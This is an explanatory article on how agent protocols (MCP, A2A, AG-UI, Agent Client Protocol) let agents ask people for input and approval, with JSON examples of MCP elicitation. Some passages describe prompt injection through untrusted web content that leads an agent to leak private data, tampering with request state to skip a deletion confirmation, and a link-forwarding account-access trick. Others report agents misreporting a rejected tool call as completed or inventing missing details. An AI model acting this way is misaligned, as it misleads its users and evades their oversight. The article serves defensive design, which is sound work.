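# Human-in-the-loop primitives in agent interoperability protocols

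## What are human-input primitives, and what would make them good enough?

A human-input primitive is a part of a communication protocol that lets software ask a person for data, a choice or an approval, or lets a person intervene in what the software is doing. Examples include a request for a missing delivery address and a command that cancels a running job. These primitives matter for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a job and carries it out over many steps, because agents now often hand parts of a job to agents and tools that other companies built and run. A question that comes up in one company's system may then have to reach a person using another company's interface, and the answer has to return by the same route.

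In one example, an office manager asks an assistant application to order Friday's lunch for thirty people. The application is the host, which is the program the person uses. It runs or contacts agents and displays their requests. The assistant's agent checks the office calendar through a tool, which is software that does one defined thing on request. The agent then delegates the order to a catering company's agent, which calls a payment provider's tool. That tool needs approval before it takes a nonrefundable deposit of 200 euros.

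These agents and tools form an agent chain, and each link in it is a hop. At each hop, the client sends a request and the server responds, so the catering agent is a server to the assistant and a client to the payment tool. The payment tool is the originator of the question about the deposit. The answerer is whoever or whatever replies to it. That should be the office manager, but the assistant or the catering agent could also reply on its own. A chain can involve many parties even with only one agent in it. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes a typical deployment of a single protocol, which may involve a user, a host, clients, servers, authorization servers and the databases or internal services behind them.

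### Four protocols and what they connect

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. The host creates a separate client for each server, keeps the full conversation to itself and enforces the consent requirements (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The current version is 2026-07-28. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main change is a stateless core, in which each request carries its own protocol version and client details so that any copy of a server can handle it. MCP uses the term "elicitation" for a tool's request for something from the user in the middle of a call.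 The tool returns an interim result containing the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardizes how one agent delegates work to another, whereas MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The delegated work is a task, which has an identifier and a state, and which can pause while the agent waits for more input or for authorization. A2A assumes that the remote agent is opaque, so the calling side gets the agent's public description, a task identifier and the task's states, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. On August 17, 2026, it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) put A2A's supporters at more than 150 organizations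 at the time. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, dates from March 2026, and the 1.0 line is still current.

The Agent-User Interaction Protocol (AG-UI) connects an agent to the application in front of the user. In each run, the application sends the agent one request and receives one ordered stream of events. According to the AG-UI specification, this stream carries everything the user sees of the agent: text, tool calls, shared state, and progress. A run can also end with an interrupt, a question that must be answered before the next run starts. According to *AG-UI Is Redefining the Agent–User Interaction Layer*, the protocol began as an internal solution at CopilotKit and has since grown into an open-source project.

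CopilotKit first built AG-UI for its own use and later opened it to others. AG-UI was not among the projects the Agentic AI Foundation listed in August 2026. AG-UI's README now describes version 1.0 as a stable, frozen specification.

The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to code editors and other client applications. When JetBrains (2025) joined the editor company Zed in working on the protocol, it promised developers that they could see what an agent was planning, review its changes and approve its actions. The two companies supply the lead maintainers. Version 1 is stable, and the project published a first draft of version 2 on July 20, 2026. The protocol is usually abbreviated ACP, but it is separate from IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which had the same abbreviation and merged into A2A in August 2025.

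In the lunch order, MCP could run between the payment tool and the catering agent, A2A between the catering agent and the assistant, and AG-UI between the assistant's agent and the screen. Each specification covers only one of these connections, but the question about the deposit has to cross all three.

### What people need from automated partners

Researchers who studied pilots, soldiers and robot operators worked out what people need from automation long before these protocols existed. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that users must be able to see what automated agents are doing and will do next, and to redirect them fluently. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, included these needs in a wider account of joint work. They argued that people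 who work together agree to cooperate, stay predictable to one another, accept direction from one another and maintain common ground. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned this account into a design method for robots.

Johnson and colleagues define observability as letting others observe the relevant parts of one's status and of what one knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It also includes the ability to read such signals from others. Klein and colleagues give the example of flight management systems, the highest level of automation in an airliner's cockpit, which sometimes left pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Both papers treat predictability as a separate requirement. It can be included under observability here, as Christoffersen and Woods did, because a supervisor's ability to predict what an agent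 will do depends largely on seeing its intentions.

Klein and colleagues describe directability as the capacity for "deliberately assessing and modifying other parties' actions" as conditions and priorities change. Johnson and colleagues define it as the ability to direct others and to take direction from them, including through suggestions and warnings as well as commands.

Common ground is the pertinent knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. During an Army exercise, Klein and colleagues saw how easily it fails. Staff entered a critical event on a large shared display. Although the information was available to everyone, the brigade commander could not tell whether one staff member had noticed it, and called that person to make sure. Johnson and colleagues add that what counts as pertinent depends on what each party relies on the others for.

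None of this research tested agent protocols, and the 2004 paper's low estimate of what software could understand is out of date. But the human needs it describes do not depend much on how capable the software is.

Now suppose the office manager's screen shows only "Payment requires confirmation" above a single Confirm button. The manager cannot see which company wants the money, how much it wants or how far the order has got, so the button adds almost nothing to observability. It gives no directability beyond letting the payment through, because the manager cannot change or cancel the order, and ignoring the button may leave the chain waiting. Common ground may also be missing, because the catering agent could treat the click as acceptance of the menu, the headcount and the refund terms when the manager thought it was a routine card check, and neither would learn of the misunderstanding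 until Friday.

### Six tests

The needs above lead to six questions about any protocol or product. Three are about whether a person can see the asker, the action and the progress (observability), and two are about whether the person can correct and stop the work (directability). The sixth, which goes beyond the teamwork papers, is about proof, meaning whether common ground about a decision still exists when the parties later disagree about it.

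1. Can the person see who asks? The payment tool raised the question about the deposit, yet the manager meets it inside the assistant. A good display names the originator and any agent that relayed the question. A2A's opacity makes this hard, since the assistant cannot look behind the catering agent.

2. Can the person see the exact action? For the deposit, that means the amount, the payee and the fact that the money will not come back. The version 2 draft from Agent Client Protocol gives every permission request its own title and room for a description, and allows a terminal command to be the subject of the request. A title helps the reader, but only the command itself settles what will run.

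3. Can the person answer with a correction? If six colleagues have dropped out, the right reply is "yes, but for 24". A protocol that accepts only yes or no forces the manager to refuse and start over, or to approve an order that is already wrong. Klein and colleagues count the ability to negotiate goals among their ten challenges because teams have to adapt when the situation changes.

4. Can the person follow progress? Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that silently compensates for ice on a wing until it nears the limit of its authority, so that the crew takes over late and unprepared. Reports also have to be true. On the forum of Cursor, an AI coding tool, a reply in the thread *ACP: permission rejection not reported to client* summarized a bug in which the agent reported a tool call as completed after rejecting it internally. The request for permission never reached the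 client at all.

5. Can the person stop the work? A stop command should reach every agent still acting on the order, or the screen should show which ones it missed. The specification from A2A obliges a server only to attempt a cancellation, partly because the task may already have finished. In the version 2 draft from Agent Client Protocol, cancelling ends the foreground work and makes pending permission requests count as not approved, while listed background work keeps running.

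6. Can someone later prove who decided what? An A2A client may act for a user or for another system, so a reply from the client's side does not show that a person gave it. Silence needs a record too. Johnson and colleagues recount a 2001 thesis by Fong in which a robot asked its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and decided for itself if no answer came in time. A log that showed only the robot's next move would hide who had made the choice.

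A nonrefundable payment needs all six, but a calendar lookup hardly does. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and advise designers to aim for sufficient observability and directability. Klein and colleagues similarly note that alarms with rigid thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. A host that interrupted the manager at every hop would do badly by this standard, even if its displays were complete.

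### Should oversight sit in the application or in the protocol?

Designers disagree about where to put the mechanisms needed to pass these tests. In the thin-protocol view, the protocol should have few shared rules and leave human oversight to applications. MCP's design principles follow this view closely: servers should be extremely easy to build, the core should provide only the minimum, and hosts should handle the complex work. Under the previous version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations, but the design of the consent screens is left to implementors. Agent Client Protocol likewise aims to give agents and clients as much freedom as possible and to standardize only the parts that both sides need to interpret the same way.

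There are good reasons for this. A terminal, a phone and a chat channel need different ways of asking a question, so a protocol that prescribed one would suit the others badly. A message format also cannot prove that anyone read the message. AG-UI's draft of 1.0 forbids applications to represent an action as user-approved when it was not, but states that "the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles". Simplicity can even increase oversight. In the announcement of the 2026-07-28 version, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, said that the older form of elicitation had been hard to support on its stateless servers. The new form lets its tools check with the user before they create a paid project or run a query that would delete data. This is a partner's endorsement in a launch post, but vendors plausibly ask more often when asking is easier to implement.

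Organizations can also add their own controls. The Agentic AI Foundation presented the revision as an effort to make MCP's core smaller and clearer, and in a later piece it urged companies' platform teams to set up "real MCP governance" around a central point that authorizes calls. Such a control point covers only the traffic that passes through it, so the office manager's employer could not use one to inspect what the catering company sends to its payment provider.

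The in-protocol view holds that oversight must be part of the protocol if it is to work across vendors, because a host can display only what the other side sends. A GitHub discussion titled *Proposal: Make permission checks required for file writes and terminal execution* applies this argument to the Agent Client Protocol. Coding agents often use MCP tools as well, and those tools may return text written by an attacker, for example in a web page or database row. That text can influence what the agent does next on the developer's machine. The discussion argues that a mandatory permission check would still offer some defense if the upstream protocol had failed to filter the text.

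Mohiuddin goes further in an Internet-Draft on MCP security, objecting that the MCP specification contains no normative (binding) security requirements. That is too strong for the current version. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several binding rules on authorization, including one that requires clients to check which authorization server issued a response. However, those rules protect credentials, and a valid credential does not show that a person understood and approved a particular payment.

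The 2026-07-28 version of MCP documents common field names for trace context, the identifiers that let monitoring software link one request's steps across several programs. Engineers can use these identifiers to see where a call went, but the identifiers alone do not record whether a person approved it. MCP Apps, an official extension that lets servers supply interactive screens, sends every action a user takes there through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

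Much of the dispute is about how many hops separate the manager from the information. The assistant's developer needs little help from a standard to show the manager everything the assistant's own agent is about to do. But the payee and the refund terms come from the payment provider's system, two hops away, and if the catering agent leaves them out, no improvement to the assistant's screen will recover them. Defenders of thin protocols can answer that vendors who need such details can agree on an optional extension without burdening everyone else. However, such an extension works only if every hop supports it, because if one agent drops the field, the manager is left with only a Confirm button again.

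## How does an MCP server put a question to the user?

In the lunch order, the payment tool needs an answer from the user about a deposit, and MCP handles the first hop, sending the question from the server to the client. In the current form of elicitation, which dates from July 2026, the client repeats its call with the user's answer attached. This form replaced two earlier versions that suited a server running as a single process but caused problems in large services.

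### From an open connection to a repeated call

Elicitation first appeared in the 2025-06-18 version of MCP. During a tool call, a server could send the client an `elicitation/create` request containing a message and a description of a form. The call stayed open until the user replied. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) banned servers from requesting sensitive information through elicitation. Its rules for client applications were all recommendations, including the rule that they show the user which server was asking.

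The 2025-11-25 version kept these forms as "form mode" and added URL mode, which sends the user to a web page. Barbettini and Dawson (2025), in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, had argued that passwords, API keys, payments, and permission for the server to use the person's account with another company must never pass through the client. Without a safe route, they wrote, server developers would resort to asking for API keys in ordinary forms. The November rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), also defined sensitive information more narrowly, as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions. A form may therefore ask for a name or an email address. The same revision made the main client duties binding.

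*Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026) illustrates a weakness of both versions with a typical large service, which runs many copies of one server behind a load balancer. The load balancer assigns each incoming request to one of the copies. Copy A receives the tool call, sends its question over an open connection and waits. The user's answer arrives as a separate request, and the load balancer may send it to copy B, which has no record of the question.

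Operators could give all copies of the server a shared database, which Roth and colleagues considered extremely expensive for something like a weather tool. They could also have the load balancer send each client back to the same copy every time, but this spread the work unevenly and lost the pending call if that copy failed. In both cases, a process had to stay in memory until the person answered, possibly for days or months. Roth and colleagues reported that adoption of elicitation was very low or blocked altogether among many remote servers.

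In the previous version, a session identifier tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued it. The 2026-07-28 version removed sessions, so any copy may receive any request, and a copy that asks a question may not receive the answer. The request must therefore carry the information needed to resume the work. This new pattern, called "multi round-trip requests", completely replaces the old one, so a server that still sends `elicitation/create` as a separate request violates the current MCP specification.

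The same version lets a server ask only while it is handling a client's request. Earlier versions had an optional channel for unsolicited requests, although server developers could not rely on clients to open it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*. The release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) presented the restriction as a protection for users, since every question traces back to something they or their agent started. The restriction also means that if the caterer's kitchen floods on Thursday, the caterer's MCP server cannot use elicitation to raise the problem unless a client happens to be calling it.

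### One exchange on the wire

Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to clear last winter's menus from a shared drive, and the drive's MCP server offers a tool that deletes files. The client sends this call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_files",
    "arguments": {
      "paths": ["menu-dec.pdf", "menu-jan.pdf", "menu-feb.pdf"]
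    }
  }
}
```

These examples omit the `_meta` fields that every request must carry, which give the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server must not send a question to a client that has not declared support for elicitation among those capabilities.

The host may already have asked the manager to approve the tool call, but that is the host's own decision. This server's developer wants a confirmation too, so the server ends the call with an interim result:

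```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "approve_deletion": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Permanently delete the menus for December, January and February?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
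              "approved": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Delete all three" }
            },
            "required": ["approved"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.Qm9x...c7Tz"
  }
}
```

The `inputRequests` field is a map, so one result can contain several questions, each under a key the server chooses. The `requestState` field holds a string meaningful only to the server. An interim result must contain at least one of the two fields.

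Developers need to take these names from the final specification, not the release-candidate post, which used `inputRequired` as the result type and included `type` and `schema` fields in the question. Under the design by Roth and colleagues, a client should treat an unrecognized result type as an invalid response, so a server built from that post could fail before the user saw anything.

The first request is now over, and the server does not have to keep anything in memory. The client displays the question, the manager ticks the box and submits the form, and the client sends a new call:

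```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_files",
    "arguments": {
      "paths": ["menu-dec.pdf", "menu-jan.pdf", "menu-feb.pdf"]
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "approve_deletion": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "approved": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.Qm9x...c7Tz"
  }
}
```

Each answer has the same key as its question. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires the client to return the request state without reading or changing it, and to give the retry a new `id` because it is an independent request. The server then deletes the files and returns a result whose `resultType` is `complete`.

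Some jobs need more than one round of questions. In an example from Roth and colleagues, a user asks an agent to mark bug 4522 as resolved. The server asks how, and the user picks "Duplicate". A company rule then requires the number of the original bug, so the server asks again and puts the first answer into the request state. When the user replies with 4301, whichever copy of the server handles the retry has both answers.

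Servers can ask questions this way when a client calls a tool, fetches a prompt template or reads a resource such as a file. The input map can also contain requests that no person needs to answer. One, called sampling, asks the client's language model to generate text, and another asks which folders the server should work in. MCP deprecated both in the 2026-07-28 version. They will keep working for at least twelve months, but Model Context Protocol advises new servers to call a model provider directly instead of sampling. Elicitation is therefore the only kind of input request that new software should adopt.

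The redesign gives server developers more work. Under the old pattern, a tool's code could pause until the user answered and then continue. Now the code runs again from the top on each retry. In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, Körbächer (2026) warns that converting a tool to the new pattern is more invasive than the new field names suggest. For example, a tool that reserves a delivery slot and then asks about allergies could reserve a second slot on the retry unless its developer prevents it.

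### What a form can ask, and what the reply means

A form can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and lists of choices. The server can require text to be an email address, a web address or a date, set limits on a number, and let the user pick several items from a list. The form must be flat, with no groups of fields inside other fields and no tables with repeating rows. The designers left those out to keep the user experience simple, according to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*.

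This format lets the user make corrections if the server's developer has anticipated them. A form with a headcount field would let the office manager change 30 to 24 while approving the order. The deletion form above has only one box, so the manager cannot keep the January menu and delete the other two. A list of the three files, all preselected, would have allowed that, and the flat format supports such a list. But a list of dishes with a quantity and a note for each would not fit neatly, so the server would have to ask about them in separate fields or several rounds.

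Clients that support default values should fill them in before the user sees the form, so a server could present the deletion box already ticked. Clients must let users review and change their answers before sending them, but a hurried user may leave the box ticked.

The reply contains one of three actions: `accept` means the user submitted the form, `decline` means the user explicitly refused, and `cancel` means the user dismissed the question without choosing, for instance by pressing Escape. In the deletion form, a manager who leaves the box unchecked and clicks Submit produces an `accept` with `approved` set to `false`. A server that checked only the action would delete the files against the manager's wishes.

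If the user declines, the specification suggests offering an alternative, whereas if the user cancels, the server might ask again later. Canceling dismisses only the question and doesn't tell the agent to drop the job, so a manager who closes the window hoping to stop the lunch order may see the same question again in a minute.

A server may question the user repeatedly by returning `input_required` any number of times, and Körbächer points out that nothing in the protocol ends such a loop. The 2025-06-18 version included advice that clients limit the rate of questions. The elicitation rules now on the official Model Context Protocol site do not include that advice, so any limit depends on how the server behaves or how the host is designed.

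The user may also never answer. The client then has nothing to send, and the server must not assume that a retry will come. This is harmless for a stateless server, because it is not waiting for anything. But the agent that called the tool still has an unfinished job, and the specification sets no deadline for the agent to report it.

For every question, the client must show which server sent it and provide clear ways to decline and to cancel. The client should also make clear what information the server is requesting and why. The protocol leaves the layout to the host and the wording to the server. A server could therefore send the message "Tidy up the drive?" for the same three deletions, and the host would have to get the file names from the tool call's arguments to show them to the manager.

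### Links for passwords and payments

A server must use URL mode for credentials and payment details. The interim result then contains a web address instead of a form. The client shows the manager the full address and asks for consent, and the manager enters the details on the page in a browser. The details go to the page's operator without passing through the client, the language model or any MCP servers in between.

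Here `accept` means only that the manager agreed to open the link. If the payment provider asks for the deposit this way, its server receives `accept` before the manager has typed a card number. The manager might then find that the card has expired and give up. Barbettini and Dawson made the flow asynchronous because payments and authorizations can take minutes or never be completed.

The client must repeat the tool call to learn the result. The server uses the returned request state, or its own records, to check whether the manager has finished on the page, and sends the final result or another `input_required`. In the 2025-11-25 version, each link had an identifier and the server could notify the client when the user was done. The new version removed both because a server can no longer initiate messages to the client. Clients should therefore give the user a button to retry or cancel. A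 host that displays "Payment approved" on receiving `accept` would be reporting something that has not happened.

Opening a link from an unfamiliar server is risky, so the client must not load the page in advance or open it without the user's explicit consent. It must also use a browser view that neither the client nor the model can inspect. Under the specification, Apple's SFSafariViewController is acceptable on an iPhone, for example, but WkWebView is not. Clients should highlight the domain name and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those that use look-alike characters. The server must not put the user's personal information in the address or provide an address that opens a protected account without a login.

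The server must also check that the person who opens the link is the person it asked. Otherwise, even if the server is honest, one of its users can trick another into granting access to their account. Suppose Alice starts a task that needs access to a storage account, and the server produces a link for granting it. Alice sends the link to Bob, who recognizes the server, assumes the request is his own and grants access to his files. The server attaches that permission to Alice's session, which gives her access to Bob's files.

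To prevent this, the link can lead first to a page on the server's own site. That page checks that the signed-in visitor is the user who triggered the question before continuing to the storage company. The server must identify the user through its own authorization system, because a client could forge the user's identity. This check is easy to leave out. For example, the sample link in Barbettini and Dawson's proposal led directly to GitHub's authorization page, and the Agent Client Protocol's designers corrected similar examples in their draft in February 2026.

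URL mode protects secrets by keeping the host out of the transaction, which also limits what the host can record. The assistant can log that the manager agreed to open the payment provider's address at 10:14, but not the amount on the page or which terms the manager accepted there, unless the provider includes those details in its final result.

### When three files become four

In form mode, the request state passes through the client in both directions, and the client may be malicious or compromised. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires servers to treat any returned state as if an attacker had written it. The sample request state in the release-candidate post was ordinary text encoded in base64, which anyone can decode, and it contained a step number and a list of three files. Körbächer describes a client that changes step 1 to step 2 in such a state and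 replaces the three file names with a system password file. A server that trusted the state would skip the confirmation and delete the wrong file.

If the state affects permissions, access to resources or the logic of the job, the server must protect it from tampering. It can use an HMAC, a code computed from the data and a secret key that only running copies of the server hold. Someone without the key cannot change the data and produce a matching code. Authenticated encryption gives the same protection and hides the contents. The official Python library automatically seals request state and verifies it when it comes back, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*.

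Integrity protection alone is not enough for the shared drive. When the server asks about the three menus, it should also compute a digest, a short fingerprint of the original call:

`d = H("tools/call", "delete_files", [three paths])`

H is a hash function, chosen so that a different list of paths will in practice give a different d. The server combines d with the manager's verified identity u and an expiry time e, and signs all three with its secret key K:

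`requestState = (u, e, d) + HMAC(K, (u, e, d))`

The manager approves deleting the three files, but the retried call names four because `supplier-contract.pdf` has been added. A malicious client could have added it, or a faulty one might have let the model write the arguments again. The HMAC is correct because the request state is unchanged. The user is also the same, and the time limit has not passed. The server then computes the digest of the retried call. This digest covers four paths and d covers three, so they do not match and the server refuses to delete anything.

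| What goes wrong on the retry | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The client edits the request state | Integrity check |
| A different user presents the state | User binding |
| The state comes back too late | Expiry |
| The call names a fourth file | Digest of the original parameters |
| The same approved call arrives twice | Only a single-use rule on the server |

The specification requires integrity protection for a state like this one but only recommends the user binding, the expiry and the digest. It also lets the server decide which parameters the digest covers. A server that took its file list from the retried call would delete all four files if it left out the digest or computed it from only the tool's name.

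A server that sends no request state has even less protection. Each request is independent, so the server has no evidence that it ever asked a question, and a client could attach `approved: true` to its first call. That is acceptable when the server only needs a missing detail, as in the first round of the bug example, but not when it needs the user's approval for a deletion.

Körbächer recommends a short expiry time because the data or the user's reasons may change after an approval. Slow users may therefore have to answer twice. If the manager gets the question on Friday evening and answers on Monday, for example, the server may reject the state and ask again. That is irritating, but safer than deleting a folder whose contents changed over the weekend.

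None of these measures stops a replay, in which the same valid call arrives more than once. This can happen without an attacker. Suppose the card is already on file, the manager approves the 200-euro deposit in a form, and the connection drops after the provider charges the card. Under the 2026-07-28 rules, a broken connection loses the request, and the client must send it again under a new `id`. The user, the amount and the request state are unchanged, so every check succeeds and the provider could charge the deposit twice.

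The server therefore has to enforce single use itself. It can put a random identifier in the signed state, record that identifier when it acts, and refuse any later call that carries it. All copies of the server need access to that record, and two copies must not be able to claim the same identifier at once. This brings back some of the shared storage that the redesign was meant to avoid, but only for operations that must not happen twice. The server can delete the record once the state expires, because the expiry check will reject any later call that uses that state.

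These measures protect the server from a dishonest or faulty client, but they do not prove that the manager answered. The client fills in `inputResponses` and could write `accept` there without showing anyone the question.

### The Agent Client Protocol's version

The Agent Client Protocol added elicitation to its stable version on July 22, 2026, and *Elicitation is Stabilized* (Agent Client Protocol, 2026) announced it two days later. The protocol copies MCP's two modes, flat forms and three replies so that a code editor that already displays MCP questions can reuse much of the same code. It does not use MCP's retries, because an editor and its agent keep a connection open in both directions and the agent can send `elicitation/create` and wait for the answer.

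Agent Client Protocol also kept the features that MCP removed from URL mode, because its connection stays open. Each link has an identifier, and the agent may notify the editor when the user has finished on the page. Every question must state its scope, which is either a session, optionally with a particular tool call, or a single request made outside any session. Clients must also list each mode they support. An empty declaration means they support no modes, whereas in MCP it means they support only forms, for compatibility with the first version. An agent that forwards questions from an MCP server must therefore translate the editor's declaration before passing it to the server.

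When an MCP server sends a question during a tool call, the agent can forward it to the editor with the tool call's identifier attached. The naming rule requires the editor to identify the agent requesting the information, so the editor could comply by showing only the coding agent's name above a question from a database company's server. The identifier helps only if the editor uses it to show which tool was involved.

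The draft of version 2 is stricter about what counts as a person's choice. If an editor cannot display a form, it should return an error, because "decline" and "cancel" would report a decision the user never made. An agent that receives an unknown action must treat it as a cancellation. Stopping the session's current work does not automatically withdraw every open question, since some may belong to other work. The agent should withdraw those that no longer matter, and it should not use a late answer to restart work the user stopped.

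The Agent Client Protocol keeps permission requests separate from elicitation. Its design document describes permission as a security decision, for which an editor can offer a consistent display and rules such as always allowing an agent to read files. A question about which of two approaches to take doesn't need that display or those rules. MCP's elicitation doesn't separate the two kinds of request, so in the drive example a request to delete files has the same format as a request for a GitHub username.

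### Which applications can show the questions?

The official TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries supported the 2026-07-28 version of the protocol on the day of its release. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes how the official Ruby client can run the whole exchange automatically. The application's developer registers a handler for questions, and the library calls it and sends the retry. The developer decides whether the handler shows a form to a person.

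Evidence about finished applications comes mostly from individual products. According to Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Elicitations in Codex CLI*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI began to display MCP elicitations in version 0.129. Before that, Vaughan writes, server developers hard-coded a default, used a configuration setting or split the job into several turns. In Model Context Protocol's post on the July release, Cloudflare promoted elicitation as a way to obtain approvals, and the monitoring company Honeycomb said the new version let it support the feature at enterprise scale. These statements show interest among companies that build servers, but not how many users have a host that can display the questions.

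A server can tell whether a client supports elicitation because the client declares it with every request. If the client does not support it, the server has to do without an answer. According to the web hosting company Vercel, agents then tend to stall or make up the missing detail. Körbächer recommends a clean refusal for destructive operations. The drive's server would then leave the menus where they are and return an error, which the assistant could pass on to the manager.

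## How does an application decide which tool calls need the user's consent?

When the office manager asks the assistant to delete last winter's menus, the host and the drive's server may each request confirmation, in dialogs that may look identical. The host can request it before sending the `delete_files` call, to decide whether to send the call, and the server can request it while handling the call, to decide whether to delete the files.

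The host's prompt protects the manager even from a dishonest server, because the server takes no part in it. If the manager refuses, the call never leaves the host, and the server never receives the list of files to be deleted. But the host has little more than the tool's name and the arguments that the model wrote, so its prompt cannot show that the January menu belongs to a disputed order if that fact is only in the server's database.

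The server can find that fact during the call and send a question about it through elicitation. This cannot protect the manager from the server, because whoever runs a malicious server has no reason to include the question, and any server that sends one already has the data in the call. *Why MCP Needs Elicitation* also points out that an answer to the server and an answer to the host bind different programs. Approving the server's form satisfies the server's business rule, but the host may still block the tool under its permission settings.

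The client answers the server's question by repeating the tool call, so the host must also decide whether the manager's first approval covers the repeated call. If the arguments are unchanged, a second prompt from the host requires another click but gives the manager no new information.

### How strongly does MCP require a prompt?

According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse tool calls. In specifications of this kind, SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason, while MUST marks a binding requirement. The page also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, in case they contain data that should not be sent out. It recommends confirmation prompts both for operations in general and for "sensitive operations", a term it does not define.

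A draft overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification from shortly before the July release appeared stricter: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and under the same overview only keywords in capitals are binding. According to the overview, MCP also cannot enforce its consent principles at the protocol level. A host that runs every tool without asking therefore goes against MCP's advice but doesn't break a binding rule.

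### Four labels and their defaults

A tool annotation is a server's own label for the behavior of one of its tools. MCP has had four optional annotations since March 2025. The definitions and defaults below come from Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the official C# library's documentation. The last column is based on a post on annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026).

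| Annotation | Meaning of `true` | Assumed if missing | What a host might do if `true` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | `false` | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additions | `true` | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | `false` | Retry after a failure |
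| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, such as the web | `true` | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are the worst-case values, so a host should treat an unlabeled tool as one that may destroy data. `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for tools that change something. For `delete_files`, a truthful developer would set `readOnlyHint` to false and both of these to true. The tool is idempotent because deleting the same three files a second time removes nothing more.

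The payment tool is harder to label because none of the four labels marks an action as irreversible. Charging a deposit adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so the developer could justify setting `destructiveHint` to false. A host that asks for consent only for destructive tools would then allow the 200 euro payment without a prompt, even though the caterer will not refund it.

One rule about annotations is binding. Clients MUST treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. Each host decides which servers to trust. According to the annotations post, most clients trust any server that has been installed. Installation is a reasonable sign of trust for a server the manager's employer runs, but a weak one for a server the manager found in a public registry.

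When MCP's designers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. A host can take a middle course by letting untrusted annotations add prompts but never remove them. A tool falsely marked read-only could otherwise run without giving the user a chance to refuse, while one falsely marked destructive only adds an unnecessary click.

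### Proposals for more labels

Accurate labels on individual tools may not show the danger of combining them. The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that get the agent to send out the private data. In the lunch order, the assistant might read the staff's dietary needs, open a web page with hidden instructions and then send an email. Tool descriptions can also lead a model to combine tools. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reproduces an email-listing tool's description, which directs the model to a second tool for removing messages from the inbox.

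Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913), on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps in the annotations in their own products. According to an unofficial blog, mcpblog-dev (2026), the proposal would label a tool's responses as well as the tool, and carry those labels through the session. Sensitivity could rise during a session but never fall. Once the assistant had read the dietary list and the web page, the host could require approval for any email. The blog also describes an `egressHint` for tools that can send data out and a `reversibleHint` that would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. The `reversibleHint` would also fit the deposit.

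Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists three more drafts. SEP-1984 would broaden the set of annotations, SEP-2417 covers model preferences for tools, and SEP-1862 would add checks before a call. Such a check could help with a tool that lists or deletes files depending on its arguments, because a fixed label has to describe that tool by its worst case. Earlier proposals included hints for secrets and unsafe output. The interest group behind the charter can only make recommendations, and the changelog for the protocol's 2026-07-28 version doesn't mention annotations, so the four original labels remain the standard set.

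MCP's maintainers have reasons to add labels slowly. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected that an early draft of SEP-1984 did not make clear how a client would behave differently on seeing the new labels. The annotations post also warns against relying on a label when safety depends on the label being true, since only a sandbox, a network rule or another hard control can guarantee that a tool will not leak data. These are good arguments against a long vocabulary, but they are weaker against a reversibility label, because it would clearly change the host's behavior by making it ask before the deposit.

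### Rules, remembered consent and approval by a model

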